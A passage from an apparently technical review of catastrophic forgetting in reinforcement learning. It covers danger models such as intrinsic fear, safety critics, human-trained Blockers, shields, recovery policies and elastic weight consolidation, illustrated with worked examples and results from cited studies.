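Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model could label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the model is. The model's error can then reduce the agent's total discounted reward by up to λ/(1 − γ_plan) times the size of the error, where γ_plan is the discount factor the agent uses when learning. The theorem allows γ_plan to be lower than the task's own discount factor, γ. Lowering it limits the reward lost to the model's errors, but adds another loss because the agent gives less weight to distant rewards.

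The constant 3200 makes this bound very loose. The simplest useful danger model for the hill marks every position above some threshold as dangerous, and its VC dimension is 1. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 12,800/N. With fewer than about 12,800 examples, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

Converting the model's average error into lost reward multiplies it by 4,000 when the fear factor is 40 and γ_plan is 0.99, which makes the requirement much stricter. The total discounted reward can't exceed 100. If the engineers would accept losing 10 of that, they need an average error below 0.0025, which takes more than five million examples. In the experiment, the agents stopped falling within 14 runs, and by then the danger list can have held only about 70 states. The danger model was a neural network with hundreds of weights, which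 would normally have a much larger VC dimension and require even more examples.

The bound also assumes that the examples come from the states the policy will visit, but every update to the danger model can change the policy and therefore which states it visits. To account for this, Lipton and colleagues add a term equal to the total change in how often the policy visits each state, multiplied by the same λ/(1 − γ_plan). With the numbers above, a total change of 0.01 would add 40 points to the possible loss.

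Both theorems compare the best policies for two versions of a task. Neither shows that a DQN will find such a policy or keep it. On the hill, the best policy for the original reward was already safe, and the ordinary DQN came close to it before losing it. Only the experiments provide evidence that intrinsic fear prevents this kind of forgetting.

### Dangers that the state doesn't reveal

Intrinsic fear relies on dangerous states looking different from safe ones. A car can hit a pedestrian in the next second only if one is nearby, so the model can learn to recognize the states before such a crash. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state. For example, a robot carrying a glass can drop it at any moment by opening its gripper. The 20 states before the drop look like any other 20 states in which it carries the glass,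 so the danger model can't distinguish them and penalizes carrying the glass at all.

A model that scores actions as well as states can make the distinction. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains a network called a safety critic, which estimates the discounted probability that the agent will break a safety constraint:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and E[…] is the average over what might happen next under the current policy. For the robot, opening the gripper would get a high score and keeping it closed a low one, even though the state is the same. (The method also uses the critic to decide when a second policy should take over, which belongs with the blockers in the next section.)

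The critic's score falls gradually as a violation gets further away, so it doesn't need a fixed radius either. If a violation is certain to occur k steps later, the score is γ_risk to the power k. With γ_risk at 0.9, a violation 5 steps away scores 0.59 and one 20 steps away scores 0.12. Engineers still have to decide how far ahead the warning should reach, which they do by choosing γ_risk.

Each approach has a weakness that matters for forgetting. The labels in intrinsic fear are fixed records of where the agent once failed. They don't drift, but they may come from an unskilled early policy. The danger model would then keep penalizing a tilt that once always ended in a fall, even if the agent could now recover from it easily. The safety critic's estimates of danger can fall as the agent learns to recover. But its targets depend on its own estimates for later states, so errors can spread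 as in ordinary Q-learning, especially where the data no longer correct them.

Some harms also happen long after their cause. If a delivery robot leaves a gate open and a dog gets out an hour later, the robot is doing something harmless elsewhere during the last 20 states before the accident. Extending the radius to an hour would mark nearly every state as dangerous. In such cases engineers need a detector for the open gate rather than for the accident.

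### Learning danger from fewer real failures

A danger model that learns only from the agent's own catastrophes isn't much use where even one catastrophe is unacceptable. Several later methods therefore train the model on examples before the agent starts. *Recovery RL*, for example, initializes its safety critic from data collected beforehand.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) tests how few examples might be enough, using a simulated car that drives around an area containing traps. Before training, the researchers put 1,000 recorded steps into the replay buffer, each marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. This significantly reduced the average number of failures during training. The paper attributes this reduction to the cautious way the critic learns from data it didn't collect.

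The same task shows how to learn from less serious events. Each time the car enters a trap, a health counter drops by 1, and the catastrophe happens only when the counter reaches zero. The critic can learn from every drop, well before a catastrophe happens. Engineers could similarly record hard braking or skids in a real car. This only works if the minor events have the same causes as the catastrophe.

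In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) supplied far fewer examples. They were inspired by how young animals and children learn fears from their parents without getting hurt. The agent has to reach a goal along a simulated pavement. If it steps into the road, the episode ends without any penalty, so the reward alone gives it no reason to stay off the road.

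The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which the agent moves towards the fatal outcome within three actions, and 38 in which it moves in other directions. They trained a network with an external memory on these examples before the agent began to learn. During the agent's training, the network compares the last few observations with the stored examples and produces a danger score. If the score passes a threshold, the agent loses reward in proportion to the score. Because the network uses sequences instead of single images, it can tell walking towards the road from only seeing it.

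The agents learned with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Reward for reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
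| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

At best, the fear of sequences lengthened episodes by about 18 per cent. With the highest threshold, episodes were shorter than without any fear. The agents hardly ever reached the goal, although Sanchez and colleagues describe the method as able to solve the task. They cite an earlier method that averaged 0.769 using a policy already known to be good.

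The single-image version shows the danger of constant fear in practice. It penalized the agent at least slightly at every step, so ending the episode early became the better choice, and the average episode length fell to 61 steps.

The study doesn't test forgetting. The researchers trained the danger model once and then froze it, so later training couldn't erase what it had learned. They didn't check whether an agent that had learned to avoid the road later started stepping into it again. The ordinary agent never learned the task, so it had no good policy to forget. The experiment suggests that a few dozen examples can provide some warning before the agent has died even once, but a frozen danger model can't learn about dangers missing from those examples.

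### When the danger model forgets

A danger model is itself a neural network, so it could also forget rare dangers. Intrinsic fear partly avoids this because the program adds states to its two lists only after a catastrophe, so both lists stay the same once the agent stops failing. Half of every batch still consists of danger states, even after millions of safe steps. The danger model could still deteriorate, since the physical cart experiments showed that networks can do so even on data that never change.

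Engineers can easily lose this protection by training the danger model only on recent rollouts, because its examples of failure then disappear along with the agent's. Limiting the size of the danger list is less harmful, since only new failures can displace old ones, but the list then needs reserved space for each kind of catastrophe, as in a catastrophe buffer.

*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) describes the forgetting problem in a network that learns which states are forbidden. The network learns by comparing expert demonstrations with the behavior of an agent that seeks high reward. If the agent earns more than the expert by taking a shortcut, the shortcut probably breaks a rule the expert was following. The network marks the shortcut as forbidden, the agent tries another route, and the process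 repeats.

Suppose an agent's first path cuts through the left side of an obstacle. The network learns that the left side is forbidden, and the agent moves away from it. The next round of data contains nothing from the left side, so small training errors can make the network treat it as allowed again. Peng and Billard call this "constraint forgetting". They note that it doesn't happen in methods that keep a list of forbidden squares on a grid. A Q-table differs from a DQN in the same way.

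To prevent this, they save some forbidden states from each round and keep training on them. They found it better to save only the states the network was most confident about than to save whole routes. A route through an obstacle also includes many permitted states, and training on all of them as forbidden can make the forbidden area too large. On three simulated tasks, their method identified the rules more accurately and produced safer policies than the baseline. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saving states, since the method also differs from the baseline in how it learns from the data.

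Networks that learn a reward can forget in the same way. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong et al., 2023) studied agents that earn a bonus for novelty. The bonus is a network's error in predicting something about each image, so it should shrink as an image becomes familiar. In the Atari game Jamesbond, however, the bonus for the opening image kept rising during training, although the agent saw that image at the start of every episode.

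This happened because the agent was surviving longer. It saw more of the later scenes between one start and the next, and training on them overwrote what the network had learned about the opening. The researchers reproduced this on a small grid with random movement. The bonus for the starting square fell, as it should, when every episode lasted 200 steps, but rose when each episode was ten steps longer than the last.

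They also measured the bonus at moments just before the player's death in a recorded game. It fell between 20 million and 60 million frames of training, then rose again by 100 million frames, when the network gave a larger reward for approaching those deaths than it had earlier. This shows that a learned reward can start to favour a danger again after the danger has become familiar, though it doesn't show that agents died more often as a result.

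Hwang and colleagues addressed the forgetting by using many small networks, each for one part of the game. When the scene changes sharply, the program stores the current network and starts a new one, or retrieves an old one if the scene is familiar. In Jamesbond, this raised the average score from about 1,900 to more than 10,000. The method beat the single network in eight of 16 games, mostly those with varied scenery, and did worse in some others. A danger model could use the same design, with separate networks for motorways and car parks, for example, but these experiments tested only novelty bonuses.

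Reward models that learn from people's preferences can also forget dangers. Designers train these models on human choices between pairs of examples, then use them to train the agent. If an update makes a reward model forget that people object to some dangerous behaviour, training with it can make the agent less safe while its measured reward rises. *FLoRA* (2025) addresses how to adapt a reward model to new preferences without erasing the old ones. It uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of changing the whole network.

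A danger model can also fail to recognize risks that its data never covered. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses safety critics that learn from the behaviour of a cautious policy. In one example, a robot has to handle a bag, but the cautious policy may never grasp it. The critic learns how well that policy avoids failure but learns little about riskier actions, such as dragging the bag along the table, even though it has to judge those actions in use. Keeping every old example doesn't help if none shows the risky action, so engineers need to collect some deliberately, preferably in a simulator.

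### When the policy forgets and the model remembers

Keeping the danger model accurate may not be enough. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained three agents on four small grid tasks, one after another, and kept all past experience in the buffer. Each agent learned a world model, a network that predicts what follows an action, including the reward and whether the episode ends, and trained its policy on imagined episodes generated by this model.

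By the end, the world model could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded moments in the second task as well as it could when it first learned that task. It also recognized the ends of episodes almost perfectly. But the policy had stopped acting on this information, and the agents' scores on the task had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6.

The agents forgot how to get past walls, which can't kill them. In the task with deadly lava, they kept an average score of about 0.94. The experiment shows that a policy can lose a skill while the accompanying model retains what it learned about the task, but it doesn't show that this happens when the skill is avoiding a catastrophe.

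Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill using only imagined episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to do so reliably in all three agents, but imitating the best quarter of the imagined episodes worked in all three, with no new steps in the real task. Intrinsic fear also passes its warnings to the policy through reinforcement learning, so it could have the same weakness, although it worked on the hill.

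When Nijjer used this kind of imitation during training to prevent forgetting, the three agents became unreliable on the lava task, passing only 19 to 42 per cent of later tests. Almost every imagined episode of that task ended within the 15 imagined steps, but the scoring rule kept adding reward after the end, so it could give a high score to an episode in which the agent had died. The world model had predicted the endings accurately, but the program used those predictions incorrectly. After Nijjer corrected the scoring, the agents passed 67 to 100 per cent of the tests.

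Engineers who use a danger model should run the probe set on both networks at every checkpoint. If the danger model's scores on known danger states start to fall, it is losing its examples, and the engineers should check its lists. If the scores stay high but the policy starts to choose the catastrophic action, the penalty may be too small, the radius may be too short, or the replay buffer may no longer contain steps near enough to the danger for the penalty to apply.

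## Blocking dangerous actions from outside the agent

Replay, restarts and danger penalties are meant to keep the agent itself from forgetting. Engineers can instead accept that the agent may forget, and put a separate system between it and the environment. This system checks each action the agent proposes and substitutes a safe one if the action looks catastrophic. Training the agent can't erase the system's knowledge of danger, because that knowledge is stored in separate weights or fixed rules. Unlike a danger model that only subtracts a penalty, the system still works when the policy has stopped responding to warnings.

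### Learning to block from a person's decisions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues call their separate system a Blocker. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of an Atari game, which ran slowly enough for a person to react. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the program gave the agent a penalty instead of the usual reward. The program also saved each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the researcher had blocked the action.

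The researchers then trained the Blocker, a small image-recognition network, to imitate those decisions. It takes the game image and the proposed action and outputs a score, and the program blocks every action that scores above a threshold. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so the threshold can start very low, even though this also blocks many safe actions. The researchers raise it only until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. After that the person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action while the game runs at normal speed, for another 12 to 24 hours in these experiments. The Blocker stays in place throughout, because the agent could forget the danger at any time.

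In Pong, the catastrophe was again moving the paddle into the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. With the Blocker, agents had no catastrophes in either game and still played well, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each. The Pong agent occasionally tried to enter the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time.

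The researchers also attached the Pong Blocker to agents it had not been trained on, including a DQN variant and an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. The previously rewarded agent is a harder test than an agent that has forgotten the danger, because it had learned to seek the danger out.

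Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in many ways. Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. The Blocker reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. An earlier Blocker had failed when the agent reached situations unlike those in its training data. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Checking the labels is therefore a quick first step when a Blocker lets failures through.

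### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the average time the person needs for each observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

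The ratio was this low because a new agent tries the forbidden move often. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the danger, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts, nearly all of them spent watching safe play.

Failures are therefore easiest to collect early, before the agent has learned to avoid them. If engineers didn't save those failures, they can train a new agent to produce more, since a Blocker can work for agents other than the one it learned from. They can also keep the agent from becoming careful too soon. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) hid the penalties for catastrophes from the agent while a person was labelling, and sometimes started it close to an obstacle. Labelling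 took about three hours for their simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot.

But some dangers don't appear early. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year. They suggest calling the person back only when the agent is about to enter an unfamiliar area, but the program that decides when to call must detect every new danger.

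### Shields and safety critics

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word "shield" for any module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the shield can remove the unsafe ones. If the agent chooses a number, such as a steering angle, the shield can change it to the nearest safe value. A Blocker is a shield that learns from human decisions.

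Engineers can also compute a shield without collecting any examples of failure. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that uses a model of the environment and a safety rule to compute the risk of every action in every state, then removes the actions whose risk exceeds a limit. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, agents with this shield broke the rule only a few times. An agent without it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training. The agent's learning doesn't change the computed risks, so the shield keeps blocking the same actions.

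Its figures are only as accurate as the model. If engineers record 50 steps without a slip, their best single estimate of the chance of slipping is zero, but by the 3/n rule the true chance could be as high as 6 per cent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a range of possible values for each probability and allows only policies that are safe across the whole range. As more data narrow the range, the shield can permit more actions.

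When a full model isn't available, a safety critic like the one in the previous section can supply the risk estimates. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic in a setting where failures were acceptable, then used it to reject risky actions while the agent learned a new task. Their listed procedure for the new task updates the policy but not the critic, so the critic can't forget what it learned, but it also can't learn about dangers specific to the new task.

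Training the critic beforehand reduces violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an agent had to move around a simulated map while avoiding a military zone and, at certain times, the streets around a school. With a pretrained critic, it committed almost no violations. When the critic had to learn during the task, violations were still 87 and 83 per cent lower than with two comparison methods, but some had to occur first for the critic to learn from.

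Old failures can mislead a safety critic, just as they can mislead the danger model in intrinsic fear. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a careful action may look dangerous if the records come from a random early policy that did something reckless soon afterwards. They therefore train the critic on behaviour it has already restricted. A Blocker mostly avoids this problem in tasks like Pong, where the label describes an immediate danger and doesn't depend on the agent's later choices.

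### What happens instead of the blocked action

When the system rejects an action, it must replace it with another. Saunders and colleagues either had a person specify a fixed replacement or made the agent choose again. The catastrophes in their experiments could all be avoided at the last moment, so the replacement required no skill at the game.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* also has the agent choose again. Its critic is designed to overestimate danger, and the program draws up to 100 actions from the policy to find one below the risk limit. If none qualifies, it takes the least risky of those drawn. This reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. But the safe alternative has to come from the same policy that may have forgotten the danger. If that policy gives the dangerous action a probability of 0.99, the chance that all 100 draws are dangerous is 0.99¹⁰⁰,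 or about 37 per cent.

*Recovery RL* solves this with a second policy. The task policy learns only to earn reward, while the recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk estimated by the safety critic. Whenever the task policy selects an action whose estimated risk is above the limit, the recovery policy acts instead. Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy train on a stored set of violations, which engineers can collect deliberately under supervision. These violations stay in the recovery policy's training data as new experience is added.

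*Recovery RL* achieved a ratio of successes to violations 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and three times higher on a physical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. Several competing methods used the same pretrained critic to penalize or constrain a single policy, so the advantage came from how the system responded to the critic's warnings rather than from better warnings at the start.

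The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The system did much worse without training on stored violations, but only slightly worse without further updates to the critic and the recovery policy during the task. On the object-moving task used for this test, 1,000 stored steps worked well, compared with the usual 20,000, but performance fell with fewer than 1,000. These results are good evidence for collecting failures in advance, and they suggest that engineers can freeze the protective networks with little loss of performance, at least while the task stays the same. The experiment didn't measure whether the task policy had learned to avoid the violations and then forgotten how.

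In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. Engineers who see this pattern should lower the risk limit so that recovery starts earlier, improve the recovery policy, or have the system call a person.

### Separate stores of safe and unsafe experience

A shield that keeps learning can forget as the agent does, because a successful shield makes failures rare. Two systems are meant to prevent this by storing safe and unsafe experience separately.

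In *Look Before You Leap*, each training batch is drawn equally from the two stores. These batches train the agent and a model of how its actions change the environment. The Blocker consists of four networks trained on a person's labels. Before each action, the program uses the model to predict the next few steps, and the Blocker estimates the probability that they include a catastrophe. If that probability is too high, a planner takes over.

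This can prevent catastrophes that need an early response. In one task, a puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step but can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from full speed takes about 13 steps and 0.15 units. The program looks ten steps ahead, which at full speed is far enough to detect an obstacle 0.25 units away and leave the puck room to stop. For another version of the puck that can stop immediately, looking one step ahead is enough.

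The full system had almost no catastrophes in the two puck tasks, while an agent with the same basic learning method but no protection kept failing even after its performance had levelled off. Xu, Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the Saunders scheme with the two separate stores. This version had far fewer catastrophes than the unprotected agent, which the team attributes to the stores. But it also had a Blocker and penalties for blocked actions, and no experiment removed only the separate stores. The team also used importance weights to correct for replaying unsafe steps so often. If this correction was complete, it would have reduced the failures' influence to roughly its natural level, as explained earlier, and the separate stores may have contributed little.

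*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a critic that learns to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fall within a set number of steps. A shield then adjusts the robot's movements to make a fall less likely. The researchers split the critic's training data between two stores and draw 80 per cent of each batch from the unsafe one, to stop the critic forgetting earlier kinds of fall as the robot improves. Five networks each make a prediction, and the system gives most weight to the more pessimistic predictions.

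When the researchers pushed the robot or disturbed its movements, it stayed upright more often than a robot with no shield and a robot with a more short-sighted one, including on uneven ground that it hadn't trained on. The critic also predicted falls earlier than SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. On flat ground it predicted them about 30 steps ahead, compared with SafeFall's 12, and on uneven ground about 25, compared with 17.

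These results support the critic as a whole. The researchers varied how far ahead it looked and whether it took the robot's action as an input, but they didn't test it without the unsafe store. It is therefore unclear how much the store helped, or whether a share below 80 per cent would have worked as well.

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of a separate memory. Actions that previously took the agent from danger to safety are stored in a "safety buffer", which training a network can't overwrite. When the agent is in danger again, the program finds similar past situations and checks whether the proposed action worked there. If not, it uses the stored action that earned the most reward.

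The researchers ran the same on-policy algorithm, TRPO, with and without this mechanism. The table shows each method's total failures during training, relative to the method that failed most on that task. The last column is for an agent with intrinsic fear.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with safety buffer | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Push a box | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
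| Avoid moving obstacles | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Push a block without toppling it | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen without dropping it | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg without crushing it | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The safety buffer reduced failures on every task, by between 44 and 94 per cent. Intrinsic fear had fewer failures on three tasks, but on the first of these it also earned the lowest reward of all the methods. The comparison tests the whole mechanism, including a measure of danger the designers supplied, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. So to test long memory alone, the researchers would need to compare the full buffer with one that held only recent recoveries. Hsu and colleagues also note that their method stores single actions, which may not be enough when an escape takes several steps.

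### False alarms and missed dangers

A shield that blocks too much can prevent the agent from doing its job. Suppose one proposed action in 100,000 is catastrophic and the shield wrongly stops 1 per cent of safe actions. It will make about 1,000 false stops for every catastrophic action. If each stop also brings a penalty, the agent learns to avoid those safe actions too.

Shields that learn from data can be especially cautious at first. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the initial shield typically treated every action as unsafe, and the agent's reward dropped. The reward recovered as the shield and the policy adapted. The shield's estimates improved most at its first update, after 1,000 episodes. The cautious critic described above has a similar drawback, since stricter risk limits slowed learning. Even a limit of zero didn't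 prevent every failure, because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

Ju and colleagues accepted more false alarms to reduce misses. They report that, on flat ground, their critic missed 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes and raised false alarms in 7.4 per cent of safe ones, while SafeFall missed 16.8 per cent and raised false alarms in 1.6 per cent. They also report an overall accuracy of about 62 per cent for both methods, which doesn't fit with error rates this low, so these percentages are best treated as a rough comparison. The shield worked best overall when it looked 25 steps, or half a second, ahead. Looking 50 steps ahead made it too cautious.

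Misses are harder to measure because engineers have few examples to test on. If they set aside 30 of the 120 Pong catastrophes and the Blocker catches all 30, they can conclude from the 3/n rule only that it probably misses fewer than 10 per cent of similar cases. The rule doesn't cover new kinds of danger, and an agent that keeps learning keeps reaching new situations. If the Blocker misses a catastrophe that brings more reward, training will lead the agent back to it.

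Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. Engineers should train the Blocker on the old and new labels together, or it may forget the earlier dangers as it learns the new ones. They should also log every blocked attempt. A rise in attempts shows that the agent is forgetting to avoid danger while the Blocker is still preventing harm, and engineers can add each correctly blocked attempt to the catastrophe buffer.

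### When the Blocker is removed

An agent can look safe for months because something else prevents its mistakes. In Pong, removing the Blocker while the agent was still learning would have led to about 12 catastrophes in 1,000 episodes.

Some training methods make this dependence worse. Suppose the car proposes holding speed before a bend, but the recovery policy brakes instead and the car takes the bend safely. *Recovery RL* records this for the task policy as if the car had held speed. The task policy needs that record to learn what its proposals lead to, and agents trained without it rarely completed their tasks. But the task policy also learns that it can propose holding speed without crashing, which is true only while the recovery policy is present.

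*RECREG* (2026) also trains a task policy and a backup policy, and it changes the task policy's learning rule to take safety into account. Otherwise, if the shield wrongly lets some unsafe actions through early in training, the task policy can get stuck proposing them because they earned a high reward.

A penalty for each correction is a simpler way to reduce dependence. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this on a small drone with a filter that replaces unsafe commands with the nearest safe ones. They subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

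r′ = r − κ ‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²

The last term penalizes the squared difference between the agent's command and the one the drone carries out, scaled by κ (kappa). If the limit is 60 and the agent proposes 90, the penalty is 36 times as large as for a proposal of 65. The agent therefore gets a stronger signal for more dangerous proposals, without having to crash.

A drone controller trained without the filter followed its route poorly when researchers added it. Such a controller can also "chatter", repeatedly trying to cross the limit and being pushed back by the filter. Training with the filter and the penalty made the flight smoother and more accurate. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way may do badly without the filter, and that the penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will propose safe actions. In *Look Before You Leap*, agents that received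 no penalty near danger failed to learn the best policy even with the Blocker.

If the shield will always be present, this dependence doesn't have to reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same filter as critical, because its robots learn to choose actions that the filter doesn't need to correct. Replacing the filter, or even changing its threshold, puts the agent in an environment it hasn't trained in. Engineers should retest the agent and filter together after any such change, and assume the agent isn't safe without the filter.

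## Protecting what was learned when tasks or conditions change

In the repeat-failure cycle, examples of danger disappear from the data because the agent has become good at avoiding them. A change of task or conditions can remove them all at once, however the agent behaves. Suppose a car learns in January to brake early on icy roads. If it keeps learning from April to November, when it meets no ice, it trains only on ice-free roads. It can completely forget to brake early on ice, with no crashes to correct it, and then brake too late when winter returns.

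Damage can also hide a danger. A robot that has lost a leg may be too slow to break its speed limit. Once repaired, it can exceed the limit again, but by then it may have gone a million time steps without needing to hold back.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes how the same thing happens within a single new task. In one example, a robot arm can already pick up and place objects, but its new task begins with a closed drawer. While the arm practices opening the drawer, its data contain nothing about picking things up, and it loses that skill before it has learned to open the drawer. The paper studies skills, but an agent could also forget how to avoid a danger that it encounters only after opening the drawer.

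### How long a replay buffer delays the loss

The simulated parking experiment in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an idea of how quickly agents forget earlier tasks. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on each of four tasks in turn: perpendicular parking, diagonal parking at two angles, and parallel parking. PPO soon lost its skill at perpendicular parking, and so did Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO policy inside that model. SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million.

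That fits the size of SAC's replay buffer, which holds one million entries. By step 1.25 million, half of the perpendicular parking data was gone, and the rest made up a quarter of the buffer. The buffer had probably lost the agent's early crashes but still held many examples of good parking.

When the tasks alternated at random, all three agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and the order of the data caused the forgetting.

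The experiment measures how well an agent remembers the skill of parking, but it can't show whether the agent has forgotten a danger, because it counts only successful parking. An agent that crashes gets the same score as one that runs out of time.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Engineers can also protect the weights themselves. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. When a task ends, the program saves every weight and estimates how important each one was. During the next task, it pulls each weight back towards its saved value, as if by a spring, and the important weights have the stiffest springs. Training then minimizes

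L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its saved value and Fᵢ is its importance. λ sets the overall strength of the springs. For a policy network, the program usually estimates Fᵢ from a sample of the old task, as the average of (∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θᵢ)². A weight has high importance if a small change in it would strongly affect the probabilities of the actions the agent took.

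The method relies on a large network having many settings that perform equally well. Some setting that suits the new task should therefore lie close to the old one.

Two weights from the car example are enough to show the effect. After its crash, the car values holding speed before the bend at 2.2 and braking at no more than 5.4. Its next task is motorway driving, where its estimate for holding speed is 7.2 too low. Training can raise that estimate through the shared weight b, which counts everywhere, or through a weight m, which counts only on stretches that look like a motorway. Such stretches made up a tenth of the old route and did not include the bend. If importance is the average squared effect of a weight on the estimate, b scores 1 and m scores 0.1. Training then minimizes

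½ (7.2 − Δb − Δm)² + (λ/2) (1 × Δb² + 0.1 × Δm²)

where Δb and Δm are the changes in the two weights.

| λ | Rise in b | Rise in m | Correction on the motorway (7.2 needed) | Value of holding speed before the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 2.54 |

Without EWC, training raises both weights equally, and the car holds its speed before the bend instead of braking. With λ at 1, nearly all of the change goes into m, so the car still brakes and learns most of what it needs on the motorway. With λ at 10, it still brakes but learns only about half of what it needs there.

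The importance scores are averages over the old task, so they understate the importance of weights that matter only in rare dangers. If the car spends one step in 200 at the bend, a weight that counts only there would score 0.005. The spring on that weight would be very weak, even though avoiding a crash depends on it. Engineers could calculate a separate importance score from stored danger states, so that ordinary driving doesn't dominate the average.

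Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related fault when they tested the importance scores on a DQN trained to play Breakout. They changed the weights in ways that should have had no effect according to those scores, but the agent's game score still fell. They concluded that the method rates some weights as unimportant with too much confidence.

They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, returning to some of them, and scored human-level play on each game as 1 point. Ordinary agents never reached a total of 1 out of 10. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, though less well than ten separate DQNs. EWC was not these agents' only protection against forgetting, because they also had a separate replay buffer and a few separate weights for each game.

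In the parking experiment, EWC barely helped PPO. Without EWC, the agent's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points between finishing each task and the end of training. With the best EWC settings tried, it fell by 76 points. Varying λ from 0.5 to 10 made little difference.

### Weights with fast and slow memories

EWC saves the weights when a task ends, so it requires a identifiable end point. The repeat-failure cycle has no such point, and neither does a gradual change such as brake wear. The method that Kaplanis and colleagues tested on Cart-Pole doesn't need one. It replaces each weight with a chain of linked values that change at different speeds.

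They compare the chain to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the weight that the network uses, and training adds or removes liquid only there. Each later beaker is twice as wide as the one before and has a narrower tube, so its level changes more slowly. For the beakers in the middle of the row, the rule is

C_k · du_k/dt = g_(k−1) (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k (u_(k+1) − u_k)

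where u_k is the level in beaker k, C_k is the area of its base, and g_(k−1) and g_k are the widths of the tubes on either side.

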